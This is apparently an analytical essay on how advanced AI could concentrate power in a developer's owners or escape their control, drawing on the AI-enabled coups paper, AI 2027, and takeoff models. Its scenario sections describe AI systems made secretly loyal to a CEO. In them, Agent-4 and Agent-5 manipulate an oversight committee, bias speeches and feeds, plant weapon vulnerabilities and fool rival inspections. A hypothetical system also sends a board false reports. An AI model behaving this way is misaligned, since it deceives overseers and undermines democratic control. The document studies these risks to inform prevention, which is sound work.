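Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the best-known case for this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power* (2025), a paper from the research institute Forethought. Davidson also discussed it in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025). The argument starts from the fact that anyone who wants to seize a country today needs help. A coup fails if too many soldiers refuse to follow orders or too many officials refuse to keep the administration running.

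Employees provide a similar check on a smaller scale within companies. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* summarises a New Yorker report that OpenAI executives once considered playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another for funding, perhaps by starting a bidding war. According to the New Yorker, the executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees discussed quitting. OpenAI disputes this and says nobody took such a plan seriously. If the New Yorker is right, the employees prevailed because the company could not do without them, whereas a company whose AI did nearly all the work could have let them leave.

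Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways advanced AI might remove the check. A leader could replace soldiers, officials or employees with AI systems that openly answer to him alone. The people running an AI project could make its systems secretly loyal to them, so that a system sold to a bank or an army only appeared to serve the customer. Or a few insiders might be the only people able to use systems far better than any on sale, for planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design.

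The last of these requires the least wrongdoing, because nobody has to tamper with the system. It works for whoever has access to it. Developers already use new models themselves before releasing them (internal deployment), as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, and outsiders may not know that such a system exists. They would be more likely to notice an open loyalty, because somebody has to write it into the system's instructions.

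The paper recommends that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one independent supplier, which would be hard if one company were far ahead, because every other supplier's AI would be much worse.

### A chief executive takes over

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, drew on that paper for a scenario in which OpenBrain's chief executive becomes the effective ruler of most of the world. The timetable comes from *AI 2027*, but this time the AI does not pursue goals of its own. The team makes four assumptions:

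- Developers learn to give AIs the goals they intend.
- Checking what goals an AI has remains difficult, or nobody does it properly.
- One company and one country have a commanding lead.
- The head of that company is hungry for power and takes his chance.

The team admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, since a developer that can't tell what goals its AIs have can hardly be sure those goals are the right ones. The assumptions are easier to reconcile if the failure is institutional, meaning that good tests exist but nobody runs them.

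The chief executive founded OpenBrain to cure cancer, fix climate change and perhaps achieve immortality, and he does not at first want to be a dictator. By July 2027 he has hundreds of thousands of superhuman AI programmers, and he expects the government to panic when it understands what they can do. It might nationalise the company, regulate it out of existence or use the AI for its own political ends. He wants a good future for humanity and also likes being in charge, so he wants to keep the government from pushing him aside. The team offers Robert Oppenheimer as a precedent. The American government withdrew his security clearance once it no longer needed him and he had begun to oppose nuclear proliferation.

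In August, as officials call for more oversight, he makes the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, using his authority inside the company and an AI assistant that never refuses a request. He puts off deciding what to do with them, which also makes him harder to catch, because for months there is nothing to discover except the loyalty itself.

The President creates an Oversight Committee of officials and company representatives, which decides by vote, and the chief executive loses his special access. Some committee members consider seizing more power for themselves, but the company's AI, Agent-4, talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Despite the committee's oversight, Agent-4 builds its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to the chief executive.

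Early in 2028 the committee lobbies the government to pool the country's computing power, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The President agrees, and OpenBrain's rivals become its partners in name while Agent-5 runs in their data centres. Their chief executives are suspicious and demand that their own AIs inspect it. The government allows this, but those AIs are weaker than Agent-5 and find nothing. The rivals are also envious, and when they still object, officials attribute their objections to envy.

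Much of the political influence then comes from commercial use of Agent-5. It spreads through the economy, the government and the army, and ambitious people ask it for advice. It writes their speeches, but writes slightly better ones for the chief executive and his allies. A candidate who pays for a speech gets a good one and cannot tell that his opponent got a better one. Agent-5 also runs the software that ranks posts on most social media sites, or writes the code for it, and slightly promotes favourable stories about the chief executive. OpenBrain's customers come to it, so it does not have to build news channels and win viewers' trust, as Tegmark's Omegas did.

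An ally of the chief executive wins the 2028 election and makes him a special adviser. The chief executive gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him, until the President is a figurehead and Chinese diplomats negotiate with the chief executive first. He could probably stage a military coup, because Agent-5 put hidden weaknesses in the army's new weapons, but he doesn't need to.

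### Which owners?

The scenario never mentions OpenBrain's shareholders or its board. Shareholders have votes and a claim on profits, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. The insiders who instruct the system may be the chief executive, a few colleagues or some engineers with the right access. One person could therefore keep control while nearly everyone with a legal claim on the company loses it.

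Shareholders would have little reason to complain in 2028, with revenue rising and competitors out of business. But their influence depends partly on the company needing their money, and it would need less of it once it could fund its own growth. They might keep receiving dividends for years after their votes had stopped affecting what the AI did.

A board's power to dismiss someone depends on other people accepting the dismissal. In 2023, OpenAI's directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, after finding that he "had not been forthcoming with them about a range of issues", according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, a digest of an Atlantic article. Staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign, and Altman returned. Those employees made up their own minds, whereas AI workers loyal to a dismissed chief executive would always side with him.

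Suppose a board orders its superintelligence to stop working for political campaigns, and the chief executive disagrees. If the system follows the company's lawful decisions, it stops. If it follows the chief executive instead, it can continue the work and send the board a false report that it has stopped, even though the directors still have all their legal powers. If the chief executive were also the founder, chair and majority shareholder, the losers would be the minority shareholders and the other directors.

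### The 2 to 20 percent estimate

Assuming the world avoids an AI takeover, AI Futures team members' personal guesses range from 2 to 20 percent for the chance that a lone chief executive uses AI to become dictator. They think the chance would be higher if small groups were included.

To remove the condition, one multiplies by the chance that no AI takeover happens:

chance of dictatorship = (1 − chance of AI takeover) × (2% to 20%)

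If the chance of AI takeover is 50 percent, the result is 1 to 10 percent. If it is 10 percent, the result is 1.8 to 18 percent. Better alignment therefore increases this danger, because the AI obeys someone in more of the possible futures. The team adds that if alignment is so hard that solving it takes a government-led slowdown, officials will probably be watching the company closely, which will make it harder for a chief executive to take over.

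The two dangers are also difficult to tell apart. From outside, an AI helping a chief executive to seize power looks the same as an AI using him until it can discard him. The executive can't inspect the AI's goals either, so the team hopes the risk of being discarded might deter him. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to check it. That should frighten a sensible plotter, but someone who wants to rule the world may not weigh the risk sensibly.

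### Altman's three endgames

Altman described a version of this outcome to OpenAI employees in October 2026, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) notes that that report relies on two people who knew what happened at the meeting. The remarks are therefore second-hand, and most other accounts are based on The Information's report.

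Altman reportedly favoured an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect the most advanced systems. He called another option the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Under it, the leading laboratories would merge or work through a single body, like the physics centre CERN, and supply models to the participating countries.

Altman's remaining option was the "Eliezer plan", named after Yudkowsky. In it, one developer builds AI that improves itself, gains overwhelming economic power and uses that power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train and run AI. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* quotes Altman as saying, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." According to Inc. Russia, he included it for completeness. The name is odd, because Yudkowsky expects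 the winning company to lose control of its AI. HK01's *OpenAI行政總裁奧特曼預判AI三種終局 最壞可癱瘓公司硬件算力* traces the name to Yudkowsky's earlier argument that whoever first mastered superintelligence would have to stop others from building dangerous versions.

Accounts differ on what "melting" means. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* reads it as a metaphor for controlling or neutralising rivals' access to computing power. Inc. Russia describes a firm that withholds computing power from others and, at the extreme, shuts theirs down. Withholding computing power would not require sabotage. The AI Futures team sketches a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue buys a larger share of new chips at higher prices, and the chips produce better AI.

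Suppose one developer has half the world's AI chips and its rivals have the other half. Each year, both sides spend everything their chips earned on replacements, and each side gets new chips in proportion to its spending. If the developer earns twice as much per chip as its rivals, its share rises to 67 percent after one year, 80 percent after two and 89 percent after three. Real rivals might keep their share longer, because Google and Meta can pay for chips with advertising revenue and a chipmaker may not want to depend on one customer.

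Altman also told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind competitors. Huxiu sees this as a contradiction because every company wants a limit on the pace of AI development but none will slow down first. Altman may sincerely dislike the single-firm outcome, but a company that keeps racing because it fears a rival will win could become the firm he described. Huxiu reports that he wants OpenAI to choose a path within a year.

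### Who might stop them

A conspiracy inside a large company might leak, as the evidence about Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. But a chief executive whose accomplices are AIs needs few human ones, so fewer people could expose him. Those employees would also need to find someone willing to listen. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* gives Leopold Aschenbrenner's side of one such case. While at OpenAI, Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about what he considered terrible cybersecurity, and he shared it with the board after a major incident. OpenAI reprimanded him and later fired him, citing a leak. He says the company told him he would have kept his job if not for the memo. The problem he reported was visible to employees, and an AI's secret loyalty would not be.

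Rivals are a better check on the owners' power if they are close behind. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to six months, which is enough for Agent-5 to fool their inspections. The AI Futures team accepts that a single group would find it harder to act against the government and the public if several developers stayed nearly level.

Another objection is that the government has an army and the company doesn't. A government that learned of the plot in August 2027 could send people to switch off the data centres. Christiano made a similar point about confiscation. In the scenario, the chief executive avoids this by never challenging the state. He lets it take over his company on paper, shut down his competitors and buy his weapons. For more than a year the government could stop him by force but doesn't know that it needs to, and after that much of its force depends on his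 AI.

The AI Futures team nevertheless thinks this danger would be considerably easier to prevent than misalignment, if a government were concerned enough to try. It recommends early transparency, monitoring that even senior employees can't disable, and a rule that AIs used inside a company must follow the same published principles as the company's other AIs. If his assistant had not done everything he asked, the chief executive would have had to ask a person for help.

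### One careful leader or a race?

Some people would accept a single dominant developer if it were careful. A company with no rivals can spend a year testing a system, but a company with a two-month lead can spend only two months before its rivals catch up. Having fewer developers also reduces the chance that one of them makes a fatal mistake. If each of five developers has an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence, the chance that at least one does is about 23 percent.

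Altman conceded part of this in July 2026. Infobae reports that he told a Y Combinator podcast that it would be terrible for one company, person or model to have more power than the rest of the world combined. He expected long-term disaster even if there were some short-term benefit to safety. The AI Futures range allows a rough comparison, on the generous assumption that competition rules out dictatorship altogether:

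| Situation | AI takeover | Dictatorship | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers | 23% | 0% | 23% |
| One developer, 2% risk of dictatorship if it keeps control | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| One developer, 20% risk of dictatorship if it keeps control | 5% | 19% | 24% |

The single leader is much safer at the low end of the range but has no advantage at the high end. The 5 percent is invented, and a race would probably raise it by making everyone hurry, which strengthens the case for the single leader. But the team's range does not assume that one firm has eliminated its rivals, which would presumably raise the risk of dictatorship. The comparison also treats the two disasters as equally bad. The chief executive's world is peaceful and prosperous, although the team warns that a real one could include a police state or genocide.

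The table rests on the assumption that the leader is careful, which outsiders would have trouble checking. Jagran Josh's *What are Three Paths Outlined by Sam Altman for Safe AI Development?* reproduces a post from The Information about "pacing 2.0", an OpenAI effort to set limits on AI that can continuously improve itself. A company with no competitors could keep or abandon such limits without losing business. Merging the laboratories would end the race without making one firm's shareholders the winners, though HK01 observes that the merged body would itself have enormous power.

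OpenAI's founders worried about one developer ending up alone at the front. In an email that emerged in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI (artificial general intelligence) dictatorship". He acknowledged the fear that Hassabis might create one, and argued that OpenAI should not adopt a structure that would let one of its own leaders do the same. OpenAI was founded partly to keep a rival from dominating the world, but it became another competitor in the race. Tegmark's Omegas gave much the same reason for starting Prometheus.

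## The view that no single firm breaks away

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, rival developers inspect the chief executive's system and find nothing, because their own AIs are much weaker. With AIs about as good as his, they would probably have caught him. Several writers expect rival AIs to stay about that close in ability. They think AI improves through many contributions from many sources, so several other companies can soon match whatever one company's system can do.

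*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls a broad family of such views the replacement doctrine. Its adherents expect AI to take over some or most of the work people do now, but they don't expect it to let anyone overpower everyone else. Even those who foresee nearly complete automation think people will remain in the economy, "even if only as capital holders and consumers". This forecast favors owners, since they are the capital holders.

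### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought one project could build an AI that improved itself until it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson agreed that machine intelligence might make the economy grow far faster, but he expected many firms to share in the growth, buying from, copying and competing with one another.

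Hanson imagined a venture capitalist who receives a business plan from a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. The company plans to keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people make other tools, and the resulting bursts of progress usually run out quickly. By his count, only three bursts in human history had a large and lasting effect on the world's rate of growth.

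UberTool's plan is very similar to the Omegas'. Its weakness is that a company that shares nothing has to outdo everyone who shares. If it employs 1 percent of the researchers in its field, they must be 99 times as productive as the others to match the rest of the world. Secrecy gives the company some lead, because it can read what outsiders publish while hiding its own results. But the lead consists only of what the company has added, and Hanson thought any one team's additions would be small compared with the knowledge everyone shares.

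His real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart deliberately used his team's tools to build better tools. The laboratory was years ahead of its time, but it never outgrew the computer industry, and other companies made most of the money from its ideas.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart had improved his researchers' tools but not their brains, whereas an AI could improve the mind that does the inventing. He pointed to evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that can build rockets. He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where a reaction dies out below a threshold and sustains itself just above it. Hanson attributed human success mostly to culture. He argued that a person who grew up alone would not build a rocket, because doing so depends on knowledge that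 accumulates as people copy one another's discoveries.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed largely about what intelligence consists of. If it depends on a few deep insights, the firm that finds the last one could leap ahead, but if it depends on a lot of detailed knowledge, one more piece makes a firm only slightly better than its rivals. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of text written by millions of people, which fits Hanson's view. Yet one fairly simple training method produces models that can program, translate and do mathematics, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Several companies know this method, whatever the measured gaps between them.

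### Before the decisive system comes a slightly worse one

Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues for gradual progress without relying on a theory of intelligence. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably have built a slightly less capable one, which would already be very valuable. Similarly, an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should arrive before one that is brilliant at it. The world would therefore be changing fast before the extremely capable AI existed, and other companies would have had the warning and the money to build their own.

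On the Friday morning when Tegmark's story begins, the Omegas' AI, Prometheus, is slightly worse than they are at programming AI. A version from three months earlier would presumably have been somewhat worse but still good enough to sell. Yet the Omegas had sold nothing before that Friday, and it is unclear why no one else with a similar system had sold anything either.

Evolution seems to be a counterexample to gradual progress, since chimpanzees are far worse than people at science. Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for scientific ability. Developers try to make every version useful, so they are less likely to go through many versions without finding a large, easy improvement.

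His argument is a better reason to expect early profits than to rule out a late jump. Suppose a project has ten steps, each of which takes a person an hour. A system that does nine of them in 3.6 seconds each cuts the project from ten hours to about one. If the next version does the last step just as quickly, the project takes 36 seconds, which is about a hundred times faster again. The nine-step system would still have earned a fortune, and rivals would probably have one too. The leader would then keep its advantage until they automated the tenth step, which might take weeks or years.

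Gradual progress in this sense can also be very quick, and Christiano himself now thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year.

### Adoption takes longer than invention

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. A laboratory can improve a method in months, but adoption depends on training, regulation, liability and habit, and often takes decades.

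Factory owners who first bought electric motors gained little, because they just replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think more and more people will have jobs supervising AI systems, and that organisations will not let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable.

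This argument is persuasive about a developer that sells AI to other companies, but less so about one that competes with them. A hospital may need years to reorganise around new software. When a developer competes with existing companies, the delay is only as long as customers take to switch. If it starts an accounting firm and has its system do the books, it needs clients who want a lower bill and whatever licences the law requires, but not permission from existing accountants. Similarly, the Omegas' viewers did not have to reorganise anything to watch a film.

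### Luuk's chain of conditions

The paper that Luuk published in November 2026 gives physical experiment a large part in slowing AI down. He sets out what would have to happen for a superintelligence to gain world-shaping power and use it catastrophically within about two weeks:

1. Someone creates a superintelligent system.
2. The system either has all the knowledge it needs or lacks some of it.
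3. If it lacks some, it gets the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns that knowledge into control of something capable of catastrophic harm.
5. The knowledge and the control together make it able to cause the harm.
6. It quickly uses that ability.

Luuk argues mainly against the third condition. A new drug may begin as an idea, but a chemist needs days or weeks to make it, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. He concludes that an intelligence explosion would increase competence in the physical world over months or years.

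He also calculates how much intelligence speeds up a search. In his model an agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *r* of all the hypotheses are productive, the chance that its next test succeeds is:

β + (1 − β) × r

Luuk sets β at 0.9 for a superintelligent agent and 0.1 for an ordinary one. If half of all hypotheses are productive, the superintelligent agent finds the next productive one only 1.7 times as fast. It is 4.8 times as fast if one in ten is productive, and 8.3 times as fast if one in a hundred is. It can never be more than nine times as fast, because 0.9 is nine times 0.1.

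That ceiling comes from the numbers Luuk chose. If he had set the ordinary agent at 0.001, the ceiling would have been 900. In this model, an agent's intelligence affects only which hypothesis it tests next. A real researcher can also design a quicker test, run twenty at once or learn more from each failure. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out discovery by reasoning alone and the reuse of earlier results. The model supports the general point that experiments take time, but we can learn little about a real laboratory from its particular multipliers.

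A bigger difficulty is whether the chain of conditions is necessary. Luuk's formal proposition is that the conditions are jointly sufficient, so if they all hold, the catastrophe follows. In one appendix he describes them as "sufficient but not necessary", but he also states there that fast catastrophic impact requires them. If they are only sufficient, the catastrophe may still happen another way when one of them is prevented.

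Luuk's own account allows other routes to catastrophe. He writes that someone with enough authority can do great damage without being especially clever, and that good instructions can substitute for intelligence, so the system need not be superintelligent. It need not misuse its power either, because a catastrophe could be an accident. The third condition is unnecessary if existing knowledge is enough. The fourth is harder to drop, since anything that causes a rapid disaster must have some powerful means. But a system might not have to acquire those means quickly if a company had provided them years before.

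Owners can lose control of a business without a catastrophe, new physics or any particular speed. Luuk accepts that purely digital work is an exception to his argument, because a program can test ideas as fast as it can compute, and he gives rapid financial transfers as a case where safeguards may react too late. Trading, advertising, software and films all fall largely within this exception. His paper gives good reason to doubt that one firm could take over medicine or manufacturing in a fortnight, but little reason to think that the owners of an automated trading business would keep control of it.

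### How a market restrains the owners and the system

If several developers stay close in capability, the one with the best system is in much the same position as any large company with good machinery. Its power over customers depends on its lead, so a small lead gives it little power. Suppose its system saves a customer $100 and a rival's saves $95. The developer can then charge at most $5 more than its rival, however capable both systems are. With no rival, it could charge nearly $100.

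Rivals also make the system easier to check. A customer can get a second quote, and the owners can pay another developer's AI to go through the accounts. If their own system is hiding something, an independent one of similar ability has a fair chance of finding it. A court can order damages from a company that is too small to defy the state, and an insurer can refuse to cover a business that won't explain how its system makes decisions. These people need only notice a bad price, a broken contract or an unusual loss, as they do with other firms, so they don't have to understand superintelligence in general.

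OpenAI uses part of this argument to defend competition. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed on 30 November 2026, says competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Hanson would add that people have long managed agents cleverer than themselves.

But these checks have gaps. Courts usually act after someone has suffered a loss and can prove who caused it. Insurers set prices from past claims, and a new kind of system has none. Two AIs that learned from similar data may also share blind spots. More importantly, customers, judges and insurers have no reason to care whether the owners are in charge. A customer who gets a good product at a low price won't complain that the board doesn't understand how the company made it.

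### Competition can also take control away

Christiano gave a much more pessimistic version of the gradual view in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expects AI to become better at pursuing goals people can measure than goals they care about. A company can measure profit more easily than whether it has improved its customers' lives, and a police force can count reported crimes more easily than crimes committed. At first, pursuing the measured goal also advances the real one. As systems get stronger, they find ways to improve the measure without advancing the real goal. A company's AI might, for example, increase profit by manipulating customers or capturing regulators.

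The essay portrays owners as victims. They hold shares in increasingly profitable companies and receive real dividends, which some use to try to change the world. Eventually their advisers manipulate them into believing, falsely, that they have succeeded. The essay also describes a more violent ending, in which some systems have come to seek influence for its own sake and a war or natural disaster sets off a chain of failures that people cannot reverse.

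The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a similar story about companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Software firms sell a tool that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their jobs. The companies that automate most can negotiate faster and complete more deals. They begin to trade mainly with each other in materials, construction, power and manufacturing, and eventually form what Critch calls a production web that can run without the rest of the economy. Each company's goal is roughly to produce more. By the time people are sure that this conflicts with human survival, they depend on the web for basic needs and cannot stop it.

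*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains why this might happen without a plot or a sudden jump in ability. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, institutions have less reason to respond to people, and those that respond anyway may lose to those that don't. The failures also spread from one institution to another. For example, rich automated companies can influence the state that could otherwise restrain them.

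If a founder told a well-aligned AI to keep her informed and in charge, it could warn her that the business was becoming too complicated for her. That would prevent much of the deception in Christiano's story, but she would still have to choose between slowing down and falling behind competitors.

Luuk's simulations give a rough idea of how much human approvals slow a superintelligent agent, although they leave out competition. In his digital setting, the superintelligent agent finishes 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one. When he requires approvals for some steps, its advantage drops to 2.8 times. Unless the approvals speed up the ordinary agent, they must make the superintelligent one take at least three times as long. He recommends such approvals for safety but concedes that commercial pressure works against them. Owners gain more by removing the controls as the system gets better.

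Developers already say they are under this kind of pressure. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people there understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). He was explaining why the company builds powerful AI at all, but a company that cannot stop building may also find it hard to keep approvals that slow it down.

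### A freight company, decision by decision

Suppose a developer uses its system to run a freight brokerage, which matches cargo with lorries and keeps part of the price. Two rivals have equally good systems. The system produces 100,000 quotes a day, and at first the board requires an employee to approve each one. If each approval takes three minutes, that is 5,000 hours of work a day, enough to occupy 625 people on eight-hour shifts.

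The staff hardly ever change a quote, and customers won't wait for a price that a rival can give them in a second. So the board decides that staff will check one quote in a hundred, after it has gone out, which six or seven people can do. If the system does something strange in one quote in 10,000, ten strange quotes go out every day, and the checkers see about one every ten days.

The company no longer needs the other 600 or so people, so the board dismisses them. This saves a great deal of money, but the company loses the people who knew how to price freight without the system.

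Contracts come next. The largest customers now negotiate through their own AI systems, and the two sides' systems can settle hundreds of pages of terms overnight, which the company's lawyers need a week to read. The board lets its own system sign anything worth up to $1 million. A year later there have been no losses and one rival has removed its limit, so the board raises the limit to $50 million.

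Then the system proposes buying some warehouses. Its forecasts have been better than the finance department's, but the directors are cautious and pay for a second opinion from another developer's AI. That AI also recommends the purchase. The directors can't assess either system's reasons, but they approve it. After a dozen such approvals, they set a target return on investment and let the first system choose what to buy.

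Some time later, the directors learn that the company owns every suitable warehouse near several small ports and that businesses there now pay twice as much for freight. Suppose this is legal and a sensible way to reach the target. The directors tell the system to stop. It does, but it estimates that stopping will cut profits by 30 percent, a figure nobody on the board can check. The shareholders, who can move their money to a rival that still does the same thing, threaten to replace the directors, and the board withdraws its instruction.

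The system never lied or disobeyed, and the directors still have every legal power they began with. But they now have much more to lose by using those powers. In the first month, the company might have lost one sale if they had overruled the system. By the end, they would lose their jobs for overruling it, and running the business without it would mean hiring and training hundreds of people while customers left.

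A founder with a majority of the votes might have resisted and accepted a 30 percent fall in profits, which would not have bankrupted the company. Competition forces owners to delegate only when margins are so thin that a company slower than its rivals would fail. A law requiring all three companies to keep the same checks would also have removed most of the pressure to delegate, if the government could enforce it.

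### The dispute of November 2026

The freight company's directors never meant to hand over the company. In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly about whether people should deliberately hand decisions to AI.

Early in the month, Altman wrote on X that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this principle should ultimately limit AI progress. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that he also opposed a future in which people perform only the tasks AI systems consider worth rewarding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested an economy of roughly that kind as one possibility in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

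On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that a consensus had formed among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company. In the reasoning she describes, people should drive less if self-driving cars prove safer than human drivers, and refusing to give AI control becomes irrational or even unethical if it proves better at curing diseases or preventing disasters. She also cites an old Anthropic product slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

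Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that only some of them thought a handover would be good. Someone who predicts a handover may be trying to prevent it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

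Amodei answered the same day in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always claimed it makes better or faster decisions, and that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for such decisions. He thinks the same argument applies to rule by AI. He considers automating particular tasks valuable in medicine, transport and software, but would limit how independently AI builds its own successors and might slow deployments that destroy jobs too quickly. He added that rival executives repeat slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

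The evidence about Anthropic's staff is thin, since the reports name nobody there who defends a general handover. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of Axios's follow-up, reports that people familiar with the company's discussions still called the belief common. Everyone involved also had a commercial interest. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares fell below their initial price that day. The executives criticising the idea run Anthropic's competitors.

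Amodei's distinction between governing people and doing tasks is clear at the extremes, but a company falls between them. Castro (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds the two increasingly hard to separate. Quoting prices, signing contracts and buying warehouses are all tasks. The freight company's board could have approved each step without violating Amodei's principle, yet by the end the system was making decisions that whole towns had to accept.

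OpenAI's essay of 30 November proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the reasoning is that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and wants all the leading developers to adopt the same standards so that careful ones don't lose out.

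Altman told the New York Times's DealBook Summit that gradually handing control to AI was a terrible idea and that developers must prevent both accidental and deliberate handovers, according to Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман предупреди за опасността AI да поеме контрола над бъдещето*. Shared limits might reduce the pressure that causes accidental handovers, if every serious competitor kept to them. But a limit on capability might not have helped the freight company, because its system only had to be faster than the staff and nearly always right.

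## Could self-improvement carry one developer far ahead?

The freight company's board kept giving up approvals because two rivals had equally good systems. A developer far ahead of its rivals could be slower and more careful without falling behind. Whether any developer could get that far ahead depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research, which several economists have tried to estimate.

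### The feedback model

Forethought, which also published the paper on AI-enabled coups, has a simple model of self-improvement. Davidson worked on it first with Daniel Eth and then with Thomas Houlden. In the model, software means everything that improves AI apart from more computing power, including algorithms, training data and better ways of running a finished model. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work.

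Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research that anyone has ever put into the problem. Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that the amount it does in a month is proportional to its efficiency. To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI doing the work has also become twice as productive. The time a doubling takes therefore changes each time by a factor of:

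2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If *r* is exactly 1, the extra work and the extra productivity cancel out, and every doubling takes equally long. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the one before, so the next three take 3.2, 2.5 and 2 months. Continued forever, the doublings would add up to about 19 months, at which point efficiency would be infinite. That is impossible, so some limit outside the model must slow progress by then. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the one before, so the fifth takes eight months and the ninth takes sixteen. A 64-fold improvement, which is six doublings, takes about 14 months in the fast case and 39 in the slow one.

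Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a slightly more general formula, 2^(p(1/r − 1)). The extra number *p* is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, or if progress depends on experiments as well as thought. A lower *p* makes any change of pace more gradual. With *p* at 0.5, the fast series takes about 37 months instead of 19. They also assume that software efficiency has a ceiling, between a million and ten quadrillion times its level when AI takes over the research, and they lower *r* a little with each doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling.

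Their simulations begin when a developer can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They guess that this would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Their range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They estimate about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten. Three years is the time it took to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. They think thirty years of progress in one year would require a major change of paradigm. The progress they describe is still slower than Bostrom's fast takeoff, which takes days at most.

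Much of the speed comes from the initial jump in the pace of software progress rather than from the feedback. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so if software improved eight times as fast as before, AI would make four years of ordinary progress in one year, even if the pace never rose again. A developer could therefore pull well ahead for a while with *r* somewhat below 1.

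Davidson and Houlden hold the supply of chips fixed, which makes their forecasts cautious. But they also favour the developer by assuming it never pauses to let people understand what the AI has built, check that it is safe or take legal advice. Owners who wanted to stay in control would need those pauses. The model also leaves out how the AI finds its improvements, and whether the current approach might stop producing improvements or be replaced by a better one. It includes only one developer, so it cannot show whether others would keep up.

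### Estimates of *r*

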